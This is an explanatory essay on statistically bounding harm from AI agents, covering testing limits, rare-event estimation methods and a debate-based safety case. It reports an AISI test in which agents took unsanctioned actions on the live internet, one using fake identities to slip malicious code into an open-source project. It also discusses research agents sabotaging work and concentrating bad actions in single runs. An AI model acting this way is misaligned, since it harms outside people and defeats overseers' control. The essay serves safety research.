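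An agent with no planned end date cannot use the same risk limit for every action, because the sum of the limits would keep growing. Its designer could instead allow action number *t* a risk of 1% / (*t* × (*t* + 1)), since these limits never add up to more than 1%. The first action may then carry a risk of 0.5%, the 1,000th about one in 100 million, and the millionth about one in 100 trillion. Unless the agent became much better at recognising safe actions, it would soon be able to do very little.

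Some harm builds up even though no single action is harmful. For example, 1,000 messages might each reveal a trivial detail about a customer and together reveal her identity. The union bound can handle this if the designer counts step *t* as harmful when its message, combined with the earlier ones, first reveals her identity. The guardrail then has to judge each message together with everything the agent has already sent.

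Adding up risk across many actions requires a number for each action, not a verbal rating such as "low risk". If "low" means one in a billion per action, the total risk over a million actions is at most 0.1%, but if it means one in 1,000 and the actions are independent, harm is practically certain.

### What testing can certify

If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

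Conformal risk control has a similar limit. Because it allows for a loss of 1 on the new case, it cannot certify a target below 1/(*n* + 1), even if the agent does no harm in any of the *n* labelled cases.

| Target for the chance of harm | Trials without failure (95% confidence) | Labelled cases without harm (conformal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 999,999 |
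| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 99,999,999 |

The conformal numbers are about a third as large because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible samples, whereas the rule of three also limits how often an unusually mild sample misleads the testers.

At one minute per label, 999,999 labels would take one reviewer more than eight years of full-time work. A large company could afford that, but the 99,999,999 labels needed for a target of one in 100 million would take over 800 years. With fewer labels than a target requires, the conformal rule sends every change to an engineer. All of these figures assume that the test cases come from the same process as the cases the agent will handle later.

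### An observed rate

When tests produce failures, testers can estimate a failure rate as well as an upper limit. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a cyber security evaluation 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The rate was 8.2%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

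The interval treats all 122 runs as independent and equally risky, but they involved different models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%). The other 79 runs included one such case (1.3%, with an interval from 0.03% to 6.9%). The overall rate of 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model.

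These intervals also apply only to the conditions of the test. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that the agents had live internet access and were trying to solve a hacking challenge, and that AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally prevent misuse in cyber security. An office assistant with its safeguards on could have a much lower rate, but the 122 runs can't be used to estimate it.

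AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts in the 10 runs as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. No known harm in 122 runs gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.4% on the chance of harm per run. But this limit depends on the reviewer's alertness as well as the agents' behaviour, since a less careful reviewer might have accepted the code.

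### Estimating events too rare to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton point out that a random sample with no failures cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing inputs from a distribution that makes the event common, then correcting for the change. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance, and the new distribution makes every input that triggers it 100,000 times more likely. About 100 of 1,000 inputs then trigger the event. Each gets a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is about 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

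The other approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so that *n* inputs give *n*² artificial activations. The estimated probability of an output is the share of these activations that would produce it. This can reveal a rare output that no sampled input triggers, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

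Wu and Hilton tested how well both approaches estimate how often a model chooses a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombining activations, and both beat the best constant guess.

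That ranking depended partly on the scoring. The methods often returned zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in deployment. They repeated the test with a formula that can handle zeros, and added a method that splits a rare event into stages. For example, if an event requires eight stages, and each has a 10% chance once the previous stage has occurred, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸.

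Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The staged method did best or tied for best when the formula penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it did better than the staged method when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Overestimating is the safer mistake when bounding harm, but a tendency to overestimate on three small models doesn't guarantee that the next estimate will be high enough.

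### From single words to whole answers

A single token is rarely harmful, so later work estimates the chance that a whole answer is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first asked five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and its mistakes may explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the questions even if every answer were safe.

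The researchers then used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of each model, which they made by shifting its activations. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They checked the estimate for each harmful question against 10,000 ordinary answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about much rarer harm. They also found that innocently rewording a question could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't show that the next user's wording is safe.

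Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe model. It starts many answers at once and gives each an equal weight. At intervals it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, copies those in small, dangerous-looking groups and drops some of the rest. The copies share their group's weight. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, the method might replace them with 500 copies that together still have a weight of 1%. If 5 of the copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimated chance of harm is 1% × 5/500, or one in 10,000.

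The estimate is correct on average however badly the method judges which answers look dangerous. If people disagree about what counts as harm, researchers can apply a new definition to the same answers and still get an estimate that is correct on average, because all of the text comes from the original model. By contrast, an unsafe model built to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

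An estimate can be correct on average without being an upper bound. If nearly all of the risk comes from a kind of answer that the sampler finds in one run out of 100, then 99 runs will produce an estimate of almost no risk, and one will produce an estimate about 100 times too high. A developer who runs the method once will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

### Extrapolating from a small sample

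In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risk across many questions. For each test question, they measure the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest chances and extend it to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of questions. If *p* is the highest chance among *n* questions, they assume that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

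This can quickly turn a negligible risk into a serious one. Suppose −log *p*, using natural logarithms, is 16 for 100 questions and 8 for 1,000. The highest chance of harm then rises from about one in 9 million to one in 3,000. If −log *p* keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the highest chance of harm will be 1.8% for 10,000 questions and 13.5% for 100,000.

The main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, the researchers predicted the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler curve fitted to all the questions underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

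The method is therefore useful as a warning, but its predictions are too low one time in three, so they are not bounds. The researchers also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions in response to the model's answers. If one secret phrase makes a model misbehave and no test question resembles it, the ten most dangerous test questions will not reveal the problem.

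### When a deployment can tolerate errors

A known average error rate is most useful when no single error can do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds an argument on this. A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe where people plan to use it. The paper's case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results.

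In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a simulated human judge decides which one wins. If honesty is the winning strategy and training finds it, the agent should make mistakes in at most a small share ε of cases. To keep this share from rising, the developers continue training the agent while it is in use. They don't know which mistakes will remain, so they assume each one does as much damage as possible. The argument then depends on *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

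The setting is meant to keep *Z* high. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a report like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They use the report only if it passes several further debates about whether it is true.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 10 or more is about one in 10 million. But an agent that aims to cause harm could take no bad actions in most runs and many in one. If 0.1% is only an average over many runs, Markov's inequality limits the chance of 10 or more bad actions in a run to 10%. The argument is much stronger if the developers can show that the rate of bad actions stays low in every run. Resetting the datacentre helps stop the agent from spreading an attack over several runs, though copies of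 the same model might make matching choices without communicating.

### A single irreversible act

With *Z* = 1, the same agent has a 63% chance of disaster in 1,000 actions even if its mistakes are independent. Retraining doesn't help either, because it comes after the damage. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and *k* is the delay before retraining. If one decision can waste at most an hour of work and developers retrain after every 100 decisions, they lose at most 100 hours before they can respond. If one command can destroy the company's only archive, ρ is the archive's whole value, and even retraining after every decision would be too late.

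Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes settings and is not yet strong even in low-stakes ones. One suggestion they make is to debate proposed actions before the agent carries them out, and to generate many proposals so that a good one is available. They expect this to solve only part of the problem. It could also backfire, because a large search for a proposal that wins the debate may select one that wins only because the judge is mistaken. They also hope that people make fewer mistakes about more serious harm. That is plausible for deleting an archive, which any engineer would recognise as dangerous, but less so for damage of a kind nobody has seen before.

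Engineers can sometimes make an act reversible instead. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a mistaken deletion wastes some time but does not destroy the archive, as long as someone notices within that period and the agent cannot erase the saved files itself. This does not work for publishing customers' private records, because strangers who have read them will still know what was in them after they are taken down.

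Another option is to require two separate checks before any irreversible command. If each check misses one in 10,000 destructive commands and their errors are independent, both miss one in 100 million. That would meet the limit for a million actions even if every action were destructive. But two checks trained on similar data may miss the same commands, and in the worst case the second catches nothing that the first missed.

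To show that the second check misses at most one in 10,000 of the commands that get past the first, testers would need about 30,000 such commands, and the second check would have to catch them all. The first check misses only one destructive command in 10,000, so collecting 30,000 that get past it would take about 300 million destructive commands, as many as testing both checks together. Testers could instead write commands designed to fool the first check, which would take much less effort, but they would then need evidence that a real agent's dangerous commands would resemble the ones they wrote.
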